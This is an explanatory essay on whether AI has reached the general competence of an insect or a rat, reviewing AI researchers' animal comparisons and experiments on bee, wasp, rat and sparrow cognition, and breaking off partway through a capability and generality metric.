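# Has AI reached the general competence of an insect or a rat?

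## What would it mean for AI to be as capable as an insect or a rat?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared their systems with animals for about forty years, saying that one is below a cat, level with a bee or past a mouse. A *level claim* is a statement that an AI system equals, exceeds or falls short of some animal. Some level claims are forecasts or research goals, and many are just meant to keep an audience from being too impressed.

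In late 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Yet several of the best-known people in the field still rank AI below common animals. They are mostly referring to *general competence*, the ability to cope with the whole range of tasks an animal meets, including new ones, rather than just one trained task. A rat that moves into an unfamiliar cellar has to find food, avoid the cat and remember the way back to its nest, all on the same night. A foraging bee has fewer tasks, but nobody resets the scene for it after a mistake. A machine could match the bee and still fall well short of the rat, so the question needs separate answers for insects and rats.

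### Artificial insects and robot mice

In a 1986 memo, *Achieving Artificial Intelligence Through Building Robots*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed insect-level behaviour as a worthy goal for AI, because insects survive in a changing world and no machine was nearly as reliable. Most AI researchers of the time wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, but Brooks thought they should have started with sensing and movement. His main argument was that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move about in them, and comparatively little time to get from there to reasoning and language. He inferred that sensing and moving were the hard part.

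Brooks built the control system of his six-legged robot Genghis, which first walked in 1989, from 57 simple units arranged in layers, with no central program to plan its steps. Each unit reacted to a few signals. The lowest layer made the robot stand up. Higher layers added walking, balance on rough ground and, at the top, a tendency to follow warm moving things such as people. Genghis walked rather like an insect, but it did not feed itself or find its way home, so it is evidence of little beyond insect-like walking.

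In his book *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast general-purpose robots with the power of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. He based these dates on computing power. By his estimate, a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to do the work of the human retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching a person would take 100 million MIPS. He put the mouse at roughly 100,000 MIPS. Chips that powerful arrived more or less on time, but the mouse-like robots he forecast did not.

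In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec himself observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Others named this pattern *Moravec's paradox*: what is easy for animals is hard for machines, and the reverse. Like Brooks, Moravec explained why robots might lag by appealing to evolutionary time. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly and badly. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel similarly remarked that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems do not, whereas AI systems solve hard mathematics that almost no animal can.

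The paradox is a rule of thumb, and the tasks it covers change over time. Recognising speech and objects was hard for machines for decades. Then basically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone switched to neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers, as LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. (A *neural network* is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connection strengths, called *weights*.) Carmakers soon used similar networks to recognise obstacles for automatic emergency braking. The paradox also involves some selection, because people don't count tasks that animals and machines both find easy, or that neither can do, since those don't seem paradoxical.

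### Cats, rats, squirrels and ghosts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, is today's most persistent source of claims about whether AI has reached the level of a given animal or person. He usually criticizes the *language model*, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, and often images, and produces text; developers can also set it up to choose actions. "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," he told one summit, adding that any house cat can plan very complex actions, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. In a BBC interview in the summer of 2026, he said that the most advanced AI systems remain less capable than a laboratory rat at understanding the physical world, according to a summary in Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026). French Tech Journal's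 *LeCun at RAISE* reports that on 9 July 2026, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he said machines cannot yet do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do".

LeCun sometimes makes a stronger claim, which is about the limits of the method rather than its present state. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes him as well known for arguing that language models *can't* reach the level of a cat. He argues that they lack a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that will follow. A creature with a world model can imagine different actions and choose the one that leads to the result it wants. Without one, LeCun says, language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said this in an April lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), where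 he also said that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. That is hard to reconcile with agents that complete a day's worth of programming, where a wrong guess about what a command will do usually breaks something. The claim is much more plausible for actions involving physical objects, such as cups, stairs and doors.

LeCun's example of a pen balanced on its tip also shows less than it seems to. When the pen is released, a toddler knows that it will fall but not which way, while a language model, in the Daily Observer's retelling, would predict one direction. But LeCun himself grants, in the conversation with Manyika, that a language model can give each possible next word a probability, because the number of words is finite. He says the difficulty is with video, where nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame. The example therefore shows a problem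 for systems that try to predict pictures in full detail, but not obviously for a system that can answer "it will fall, and I can't tell which way".

As evidence for the ranking, he pointed out at the Paris summit that nobody has a fully self-driving car or a domestic robot, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The lack of these machines shows that AI falls short of people in the physical world. But cats do not drive or load dishwashers either, so showing that AI falls short of a cat requires a further argument or a direct test.

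Richard Sutton focuses on how animals learn. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding *reinforcement learning*, in which an *agent* (a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Much of the method deals with rewards that arrive late. In a board game, to take LeCun's example, the player learns whether a move was good only when the game is over, so the learning procedure has to assign credit or blame to the individual moves afterward. Sutton thinks animals learn in broadly this way, from what happens to them rather than by copying correct answers. "Squirrels don't go to school," he told Patel. He also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only "a small veneer on the surface".

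By 2026 Sutton gave language a somewhat larger share of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation about the company the two founded, he puts it at 20 or 25 percent. Neither this estimate nor his earlier description of language as a veneer comes from a measurement. He still uses squirrels as an example, saying that they use abstractions and get into a bird feeder whatever obstacles its owner puts in the way. He says the field has been working on the wrong part of the problem, and his main complaint is that a language model's weights never change once people are using it, but he does not explicitly rank AI below the squirrel.

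Patel replied that such a model does adapt within a conversation, for instance by starting a mathematics problem again when its approach is failing. Javed accepts that new text changes what the model does next, but he and Sutton do not count this as learning in the sense they care about. The disagreement matters for any comparison with a rat, which keeps learning during the experiment. A language model with fixed weights can improve from trial to trial only through the record of earlier trials in its input text.

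Google's Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by using imagined futures to guide its decisions, as the Daily Observer notes. Sutton therefore went too far when he told Sequoia's interviewers that the field has no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on concepts that the system discovers for itself.

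LeCun and Sutton both run companies that are betting against language models, so neither is a neutral judge of the comparison. They could still be right, and both held these views before they had investors.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) after listening to Patel's interview with Sutton. He argued that language-model research is "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals, and that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds (quoted in Hua, *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*). Animals are born with a great deal built in. On Patel's podcast two weeks later, Karpathy gave the example of a zebra, which runs soon after birth (summarised in TeamDay, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2025). A language model instead inherits the patterns of human writing, and training with rewards then shapes it. Karpathy repeated the view in a 2026 talk at Sequoia, according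 to notes also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, but allowed that it may be "a little bit of philosophizing".

If he is right, asking whether AI has reached the level of a rat is a bit like asking whether a jet has reached the level of a sparrow. A jet can carry three hundred people across an ocean but cannot land on a twig. One can still ask whether AI can do a specific thing that a rat can do, and get a definite answer. All three men take their examples from mammals, so they offer little help with insects.

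### Three meanings of a level claim

People who disagree about whether AI has reached an animal's level often mean different things by "level". Moravec's timetable was about *equal computing power*, meaning that the machine performs as many operations per second as the animal's brain does, by some estimate. A good laptop now reaches roughly the 100,000 MIPS that he assigned to the mouse, but that doesn't make it behave like a mouse. Computing power limits what a machine could do with the right program, but it is very little evidence that anyone has written or trained that program.

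A claim that AI is as capable as an animal can also rest on an *equal score on a chosen task*. Engineers have raced small wheeled robots through mazes in micromouse contests since the late 1970s. The robot explores a maze of 16 by 16 squares, works out a quick route and then drives it in seconds, probably faster than a live mouse would. But its builders know in advance how wide the squares will be and that every wall will stand at a right angle. The robot would get stuck on a sock left in the corridor, which a mouse would climb over.

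*Equal range across tasks* is the most demanding reading, and the one that general competence requires. In Sutton's bird feeder example, a squirrel still reaches the food after someone moves the pole, greases it and hangs a baffle underneath, and the same squirrel also buries nuts and dodges the neighbour's dog. A machine of equal range would have to do all of this without fresh training for each task. *Capability* is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and *generality* is how evenly it succeeds across all tasks up to that difficulty. Several researchers have tried to turn generality into a formal measure. The proposed *embodied Turing test* requires something close to equal range, because an artificial animal would have to behave, in a body, as skilfully as the living one.

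A claim that AI is as capable as a rat is a claim about the things rats do, so it is reasonable to test AI on those things, even though a rat would score nothing on tests designed for language models. Defenders of AI could make a better objection, which is that a robot's performance also depends on its body. When a robot drops a cup, the fault may lie in its control program or in a cheap gripper, and anyone evaluating the program has to find a way to tell which.

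### What a fair test has to control

Psychologists met similar difficulties long ago with animals. Animals cannot explain themselves, so researchers in *comparative cognition*, the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems, infer abilities from behaviour. Two abilities come up often. *Object permanence* means behaving as though an object still exists when it is out of sight. *Working memory* means keeping track of recent events for use within the same task, such as which arms of a maze the animal has already visited. Machines can show parts of such abilities without the rest. LeCun said in Paris that AMI Labs' video models can already flag physically impossible events. A ball that vanished while behind a screen would be one such event, but an animal that wants the ball also has to walk round the screen to get it.

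Any score should be compared with the *chance level*, the score that random behaviour would get. If food is behind one of two doors, the chance level is 50 percent. A score from only a few trials can still mislead. An animal or program that guesses will get at least seven out of ten right about 17 percent of the time, but at least seventy out of a hundred right only about once in 25,000 such tests.

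Another risk in testing AI is that the task was part of the system's training. A *held-out test* uses tasks that were not in the training data and that the developers did not see during training. The classic animal experiments are hard to use this way with language models, because psychologists have published descriptions of them, including the correct choices, and a model's training data may well contain those descriptions.

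*Sample efficiency*, finally, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given performance. Animals usually look far better than machines by this standard, but the ranking may well change depending on whether an experimenter counts trials, hours or bytes, and whether they allow for what the animal inherited. LeCun often points out that a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in the first four years as there is in all the public text on the internet, roughly 10^14 bytes. Counted in bytes, then, the child has not learned from so little. Karpathy's zebra runs with hardly any practice because its ability to run evolved over far too many generations to tabulate as training data.

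## What can bees, rats and sparrows do, and how flexible are they?

Karpathy's zebra runs soon after birth because of what it inherited. To find out what animals can do beyond their inheritance, experimenters give them problems that none of their ancestors could have met, such as reaching a flower under a sheet of Plexiglas or driving a small car with copper bars for controls. How the animal solves the problem also matters, because animals often succeed by a simpler method than the experimenter had in mind, and a machine could then match them by using the same method.

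### Honeybees learn "same" and "different"

A honeybee's brain takes up about one cubic millimetre and has fewer than a million neurons. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews a 2001 experiment by Giurfa and four colleagues in which bees learned a rule about the relation between two things. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze to collect sugar water. At the entrance it passed a sample, such as a blue disc. At the fork it saw a blue disc on one arm and a yellow disc on the other, with the sugar water behind the disc that matched. The sample changed from visit to visit and the reward switched arms at random, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

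After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal black-and-white stripes, which the bees had never seen in the maze. The bees chose the stripes that matched the sample. Bees trained on stripes or smells also chose the matching colour when tested with colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample. Giurfa concludes that bees have concepts of sameness and difference, because an association between sugar and a blue disc would not help a bee choose between stripes.

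The bees' scores were modest. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) puts their average at around 75 percent correct, where chance is 50. It also notes that a bee can learn a simple link between a colour or smell and food in about three trials, compared with 60 for this task. A review, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, credits the bees with "perfect transfer", which can only mean that they did about as well with new patterns as with old ones.

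Sceptics suggest that the bees were just showing *flower constancy*, the habit of sticking to one kind of flower for as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that the habit depends on getting food from the flower, and the sample at the entrance never gave any. Flower constancy would also not explain the bees that learned to choose the option that differed from the sample.

Cope and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation, based on a working model of part of the bee's brain. Cells in the *mushroom bodies*, a region involved in learning, respond up to 50 percent less to something the bee has just seen or smelled. In the model, a few other neurons add up the activity of these cells and fire only when the total is high, which happens only when the stimulus is new. The model then only has to learn from the sugar whether to approach new things or avoid them. This rule applies equally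 to discs and stripes, so it carries over without further learning, and the model's scores rise at about the same rate as the bees' did. A bee that appears to judge two things to be the same may therefore only be detecting that it saw the thing a moment ago.

This would not explain Giurfa's account of bees that matched a sample of two or three items to a display with the same number, even when the colours, shapes and arrangement had all changed. The bees began to fail at four items. But bees can also make a problem easier by how they move. According to *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, they can solve a spatial problem by flying in a stereotyped way and inspecting the parts of each pattern one after another, so that they need only a simple discrimination. A very small network can already do the Y-maze task.

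### Bumblebees with strings, balls and boxes

Giurfa concedes that nobody can control what a free-flying honeybee has already learned in the field. Bumblebees will live in a box in the laboratory, so experimenters know much more about what the bees have seen before. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, put blue artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table, each with a string that stuck out at the edge. A bee had to pull the string to get the sugar water. None of 291 untrained bees did this in a first five-minute attempt, and most of their efforts went into trying to reach the flower through the top of the table. Two of 25 bees succeeded on a second attempt, after moving the string by accident. The experimenters trained 23 of 40 bees by placing the flower further under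 the table in four steps, which took an average of about five hours per bee.

Watching another bee helped a great deal. Twenty-five bees watched from a transparent chamber while a trained bee pulled the string ten times, and 15 of them then solved the task on their own. Another 15 bees watched the experimenters pull the flower out with a thin nylon thread, without a bee, and none of them could solve the task afterwards.

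The successful observers seem to have learned where to go, and then discovered the pulling by trial and error, encouraged by the sight of the flower moving towards them. Alem and colleagues gave 27 further observers a long string coiled up under the table, so that the first tugs did not bring the flower any closer. A bee that understood that the string was attached to the flower should have kept pulling, but all 27 failed. Macaques and wolves have passed this kind of test. With enough practice, some bees can manage without seeing the flower move at first. Of eight bees that had pulled strings more than 20 times, three pulled in the coiled one.

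The technique still spread among bees. The team put one trained bee in each of three colonies, and after 150 paired visits to the flowers, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull strings. In three colonies without a trained bee, none of 166 foragers learned. In one colony, the technique kept spreading after the trained bee had died.

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, rewarded bees for rolling a ball to a target. Milius (2017), in *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, reports that ten bees that had watched an expert do it three times succeeded in almost every trial. Bees that saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet did less well, and only a few bees solved the task without a demonstration. The expert had rolled a ball a long way, but most of the successful observers used the ball nearest the target,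 even when it was a different colour. They had apparently learned what result to produce and found an easier way to produce it.

The task may not have been very foreign to the bees. Dave Goulson, who studies bumblebees at the University of Sussex, told Milius that bees drag nesting material while walking backwards, as they did with the ball, and sometimes remove fat, almost ball-like grubs from the nest in a similar way.

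Bumblebees had much more trouble with a box that took two steps to open. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box on which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days, which is longer than most bumblebees spend foraging in their lives. No bee opened one. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some bees opened an easier, one-step box without being shown how, although they were less proficient than bees that had learned alongside an expert.

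Bees in training for the two-step box refused to touch the blue tab until the experimenters put sugar under it, and they lost interest if the experimenters withdrew this extra reward too quickly. Fifteen untrained bees then each foraged beside a trained demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions, and five learned to open the box without ever getting sugar for the blue tab.

All five successful observers had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Five other observers had a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately, and all five failed. An observer following close behind a squeezing bee goes through much the same motions, so it may have learned one long action that ends in sugar rather than a plan with two parts. Bees can therefore learn from each other something they would almost certainly never discover alone, but they seem very bad at doing something useless now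 because it will help later.

That makes a result from June 2026 surprising. Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues placed a bumblebee in an arena about three centimetres high, too low for flying, with a blue "flower" on the ceiling just out of reach. According to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, 16 of 22 bees rolled a foam ball into a pit under the flower and climbed on it. Nobody had trained them to roll the ball, according to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*. A few others hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there, which the experimenters counted as failure. The 2026 experiment is an insect version of Wolfgang Köhler's, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

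That is true of the solution but misleading about the ball. Prisco explains in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* that in an earlier stage the ball covered the flower, and the bees got their sugar by pushing it away. The team's *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) lists this as part of the pre-training. Bees that had encountered only the flower, or neither object, failed the test. No group had encountered the ball without getting sugar for moving it, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity with the ball would have been enough. The earlier reward may also be why the ball was so much easier for the bees than the blue tab, which had never led to sugar.

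Still, a bee that pushed the ball around only because it associated the ball with a reward would not reliably leave it in the right place. The experimenters tested this by putting up barriers so that bees could not see the flower from where the ball started. About 80 percent of a new group of bees got the ball under the flower, according to Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026). String-pulling bees had depended on seeing the flower come closer, but these bees must have remembered where it was. The result is the best evidence so far that an insect can act with an unseen goal in mind, and other laboratories should try to repeat it.

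### The wasp that repeats itself

For decades, philosophers and cognitive scientists based a very different view of insects on a single anecdote. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she does this forty times in a row and never takes the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story for thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

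Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who invented the test and described it in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps learned, some sooner than others, to drag the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that skipped the inspection after four rounds on two of the test days and after seven on the last. The popular science book that seems to be the source of the modern version mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but later writers left it out.

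Jane Brockmann published the most careful version of the test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection to the end, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer is right that the anecdote is misleading as a description of digger wasps, let alone of insects, but more than a third of Brockmann's wasps did more or less what it describes.

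The repetition may also make more sense than it seems. Brockmann thought it protected the wasp against prey getting stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner, who studied another species in the 1950s, found that some wasps used the trip inside to turn round, so skipping it meant learning a new manoeuvre. The caterpillar-hunting wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* repeated itself up to twenty times in the same test. Yet this wasp looks after several nests at once, and the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends showed that she remembers from one inspection how much food each larva needs, sometimes until the next day. Nobody could have predicted that memory from the repetition, and a single test of a machine can likewise make it look less capable, or more capable, than it is.

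### Rats: maps and causes

Rats can learn the layout of a maze without any reward. Edward Tolman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Charles Honzik showed this in an experiment published in 1930. They let hungry rats run through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. Rats that found food at the end improved steadily, while another group found nothing for ten days and kept taking wrong turns. On the eleventh day food appeared, and by the next day these rats were making about as few errors as those that had found food all along. They had already been learning the layout but had no reason to avoid wrong turns until there was food at the end. This supported Tolman against the many psychologists of the 1930s who thought that a rat in a maze learns a series of turns, each strengthened by the food at the end.

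In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman proposed that rats build up something like a map of their surroundings. His most famous evidence was a test of shortcuts. Rats learned to reach food by a roundabout path. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones, fanning out from the same area. About 36 percent of the rats took the one that led almost exactly to where the food had been, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. But a lamp had been shining near the food, so the rats could have been heading for the light. Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko found in 2013 that rats failed to take a new shortcut but would take one they had used before.

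The evidence for learning without reward is strong, but the evidence for a mental map good enough to yield new shortcuts is weaker. Neuroscience has made the map idea more credible. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, a discovery for which O'Keefe later shared a Nobel Prize. These cells show that the brain tracks position, but an animal would need to do that to follow a familiar route as well as to use a map. Tolman and Honzik's result may be the harder one for AI to match. Their rats learned which places lead to which before they had any use for the knowledge, and that is a good part of what LeCun means by a world model.

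Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, tested whether rats can distinguish causing something from merely observing it. People make this distinction when they take a falling barometer as a sign of rain but don't expect rain after pushing the needle down by hand. In the first study, 32 rats with no previous experience of experiments saw a light that was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food, so that the light looked like the cause of both. In the test, some rats heard the tone without doing anything and went to look for food. Others heard it when they pressed a newly added lever, and they looked less. Blaisdell explained at a meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that a rat that hears the tone infers that the light must have occurred, and so expects food. A rat that made the tone itself has no reason to think there was a light.

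*The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, a follow-up from the same group, points out that an association between tone and food should work the same way whoever produces the tone. But Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the rats that pressed the lever looked for food less because they were busy pressing it, and a rat can't easily press a lever and search the food trough at the same time. Blaisdell's team had tried to guard against this. They trained other rats so that the tone came before the light and the food, as a cause rather than a side effect, and those rats did look for food after making the tone themselves. Defenders of the associative account can answer that a weak expectation of food is easier to disrupt than a strong one.

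Bowers and Timberlake (2018) make a more basic objection, to treating a lever press as an intervention at all. They say the 2006 study treated the press like any other possible cause. The follow-up compared the rats' own actions with unfamiliar outside events, and Bowers and Timberlake call it dubious to assume that a rat would see a new event as the cause of whatever came next. Rats do behave differently towards a tone they have made and one they have only heard. It is still unsettled whether this requires a causal model, and reproducing the behaviour in a machine would not settle the question.

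### Hide-and-seek and a small car

*Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Hide-and-Seek in Rats* (2019) describes how Annika Reinhold and colleagues taught six adolescent rats to play hide-and-seek with a person. They played in a 30-square-metre room with boxes and screens to hide behind, and the rats' reward was tickling and rough play rather than food. A rat was supposed to seek if the experimenter shut it in a starting box and opened the box later, and to hide if the box stayed open. All six rats learned to seek within a couple of weeks, and five also learned to hide and to switch between the two roles.

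The rats' choices suited the game. When hiding, they kept fairly quiet and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones. When seeking, they checked places where the experimenter had hidden before. Some ran off and hid again after being found, which delayed the tickling. This behaviour is consistent with understanding the roles, but rats prefer dark places anyway, and the training was gradual. The experiment is stronger evidence about learning, because a handful of young animals learned two sets of rules, and a signal that told them which set applied, in about two weeks and for the sake of play.

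Elizabeth Crawford, Kelly Lambert and colleagues at the University of Richmond taught rats to drive a car made from a clear plastic food container on wheels, and reported the experiment in *Enriched Environment Exposure Accelerates Rodent Driving Skills* (2020). The rat stood on an aluminium plate and gripped one of three copper bars, which completed an electrical circuit and drove the car left, right or straight ahead. The experimenters rewarded the rats with pieces of breakfast cereal and trained them in stages, first to enter the car, then to touch a bar, then to drive to the cereal from further away and from different angles. Rats that had lived in large cages with companions and objects to climb on learned to drive better than rats from ordinary laboratory cages.

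Evolution had not prepared rats to steer with copper bars, and in the car their movements no longer had their usual effects, but they still learned to drive to a goal. They relied heavily on staged training, as the string-pulling bees did, and they drove in a small, empty arena. The rats' ability to learn such an unfamiliar task is more interesting than the driving itself, and a program that could drive the same car to the same piece of cereal would not necessarily have that ability.

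### Sparrows at the bus station

House sparrows live around people on every continent except Antarctica, and some have learned to open an automatic door. *House Sparrows Open an Automatic Door* (1991) describes sparrows entering a bus station cafeteria in Hamilton, New Zealand, by hovering in front of the door's sensor, or by perching on top of it and leaning over until the door opened. Nobody had trained the birds or seen how the first one learned. It could have learned by trial and error, since fluttering past the sensor by accident would have opened the door immediately, and any bird that followed another through would have had an example to learn from.

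András Liker and Veronika Bókony gave captive sparrows a familiar feeder that the birds had to open in an unfamiliar way. Groups of six opened feeders four times as often as groups of two, and eleven times faster, according to *Larger Groups Are More Successful in Innovative Problem Solving in House Sparrows* (2009). The larger groups probably did better because they were more likely to include a bird with the right skill or experience. A claim about the sparrow's level of competence therefore has to specify whether it applies to a typical bird, the best bird or a flock.

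Sparrows' willingness to try new things matters too, and it varies within the species. In *A Taste for Novelty in Invading House Sparrows* (2005), Lynn Martin and Lisa Fitzgerald compared sparrows from Colón, Panama, where the species had arrived about thirty years earlier, with sparrows from Princeton, New Jersey, where it had lived for about 150 years. The Panama birds approached and ate unfamiliar foods more readily, which is useful in a new country but risky where a bird already knows what is edible. But nobody has done the equivalent of the coiled-string test at the cafeteria door, so we know more about what sparrows achieve than about how they do it.

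### One ability or many?

Rats can run mazes, drive cars and play games. Do they use one general ability for all of these, or a separate one for each? Researchers can investigate this by giving many rats the same set of tests. If rats that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a statistical method called factor analysis can summarise the pattern in a single *general factor*. Human intelligence tests show this pattern, and psychologists call the factor *g*.

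Britt Anderson found signs of a general factor in rats, and a link between it and brain size, in *Evidence from the Rat for a General Factor* (1993). Louis Matzel and colleagues followed with a larger study of mice, *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (2003). They gave 56 mice five learning tasks that relied on different senses and motives, including a water maze, choosing between odours and learning to fear a sound. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation. Mice with a higher general score also explored more, so the factor may partly reflect boldness or calmness.

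Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik built on such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They argued that general intelligence did not originate with humans, that rodents and primates both show it, and that primate species differ in how much of it they have. In *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?* (2017), Huber objected that rigorous tests suited to each species had not supported these claims, either between species or within them. He also warned against generalising from rodents and primates to other animals, and against comparing species by the number of published reports of clever behaviour, a measure that favours heavily studied animals.

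Evidence for a general factor of intelligence is patchy outside mammals. In 2021 Aellen and colleagues published *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*, and another team later reanalysed the data. In 2024 Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues claimed only "possible evidence" for a general factor in honeybees.

Even an undisputed general factor would not show that rats have general competence, because the factor describes how individuals differ, not how much they can do. If all rats were equally good at every task, their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor. In a species that could do only five simple things, a factor might appear just because some individuals were ill and did worse at all five.

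The main alternative is that an animal is a collection of specialised abilities, each shaped by a problem its ancestors faced. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the American West, hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later, but it isn't outstanding at everything else. The classic evidence in rats comes from a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling, in which rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. The experimenters then made some rats ill, and these rats afterwards avoided the flavour but not the light and noise. Other rats got an electric shock instead, and they avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. A learner with no built-in expectations would have linked either signal to either outcome, but the rats behaved as though they already expected food to cause illness and noises to come with sudden pain.

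Neither view easily fits all the evidence. Garcia and Koelling's rats show that learning comes with built-in biases, but specialised abilities alone don't explain how rats learn to drive. The bumblebees that moved a ball probably applied their ordinary skill at dragging and pushing things to a problem that no bumblebee has in nature. Much of animals' flexibility may come from putting old abilities to new uses. If so, to equal a rat, a machine would need both a broad stock of such abilities and some way of redirecting them.

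### An ordinary day

Most of these experiments removed the difficulties an animal normally faces. The bees had no spiders to avoid, and someone refilled the flowers. An artificial system with the general competence of one of these animals would have to handle an ordinary day as well as the experimental tasks, with one body and no help from an engineer between tasks.

| | Bee | Rat | House sparrow |
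|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Fly in gusts of wind, land on a swaying flower, and walk through a crowded, dark nest | Run, climb, swim and squeeze through gaps, often in the dark and guided by whiskers | Take off steeply, fly between branches or parked cars, and land on a twig or gutter |
| Finding food | Learn which flowers are paying today, work out how to open them, and switch when they run dry | Search a changing area, and sample unfamiliar food in small amounts in case it is poisonous | Find seeds and scraps, catch insects for the chicks, and notice new sources such as a café |
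| Getting home | Fly back from hundreds of metres or even kilometres away, using the sun, the distance flown and remembered views | Return to the burrow from anywhere in its range, and find another way if something blocks the usual one | Return to the same nest hole many times a day while there are chicks to feed |
| Avoiding predators | Escape from crab spiders that wait on flowers, and from birds | Watch for cats and owls, and choose between freezing and running for cover | Look up often while feeding, respond to alarm calls, and get away from hawks and cats |
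| Learning from a few tries | Link a colour or scent with food after about three visits | Avoid a taste after a single illness; mice can learn the way to water in a labyrinth after about ten rewards | Take up a new food or feeder, sometimes with other birds as a guide |

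## Can animals and machines be ranked on one scale?

A honeybee can fly home from several kilometres away, which no rat can do. A rat can learn both sides of hide-and-seek in about two weeks, which probably no bee can do. Anyone who wants to rank the two, let alone place a machine between them, has to decide how much each ability counts. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure animals and machines on the same terms and ended up with two numbers instead of one.

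### Capability and generality

The researchers first give every task a difficulty, h. This number can come from the task itself, such as how many smells a rat has to remember or how badly a picture is distorted. It can also come from other agents' results, so that a task counts as hard if most of them fail it. The researchers then calculate ψ(h), the share of tasks at each difficulty that an agent passes. The curve of ψ(h) against difficulty typically starts high and falls as the tasks get harder.

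*Capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that passes every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5. Adding more easy tasks to the test can raise an agent's average score, but not its capability.

*Generality* depends on where the agent's successes fall, so it needs one more quantity:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

M is large if many of the successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability it is smallest, at Ψ²/2, when the agent passes all the easy tasks before it passes any hard ones. The *spread*, S, measures how far the agent departs from that pattern, and generality, Γ, is one divided by the spread:

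S = √(2M − Ψ²)

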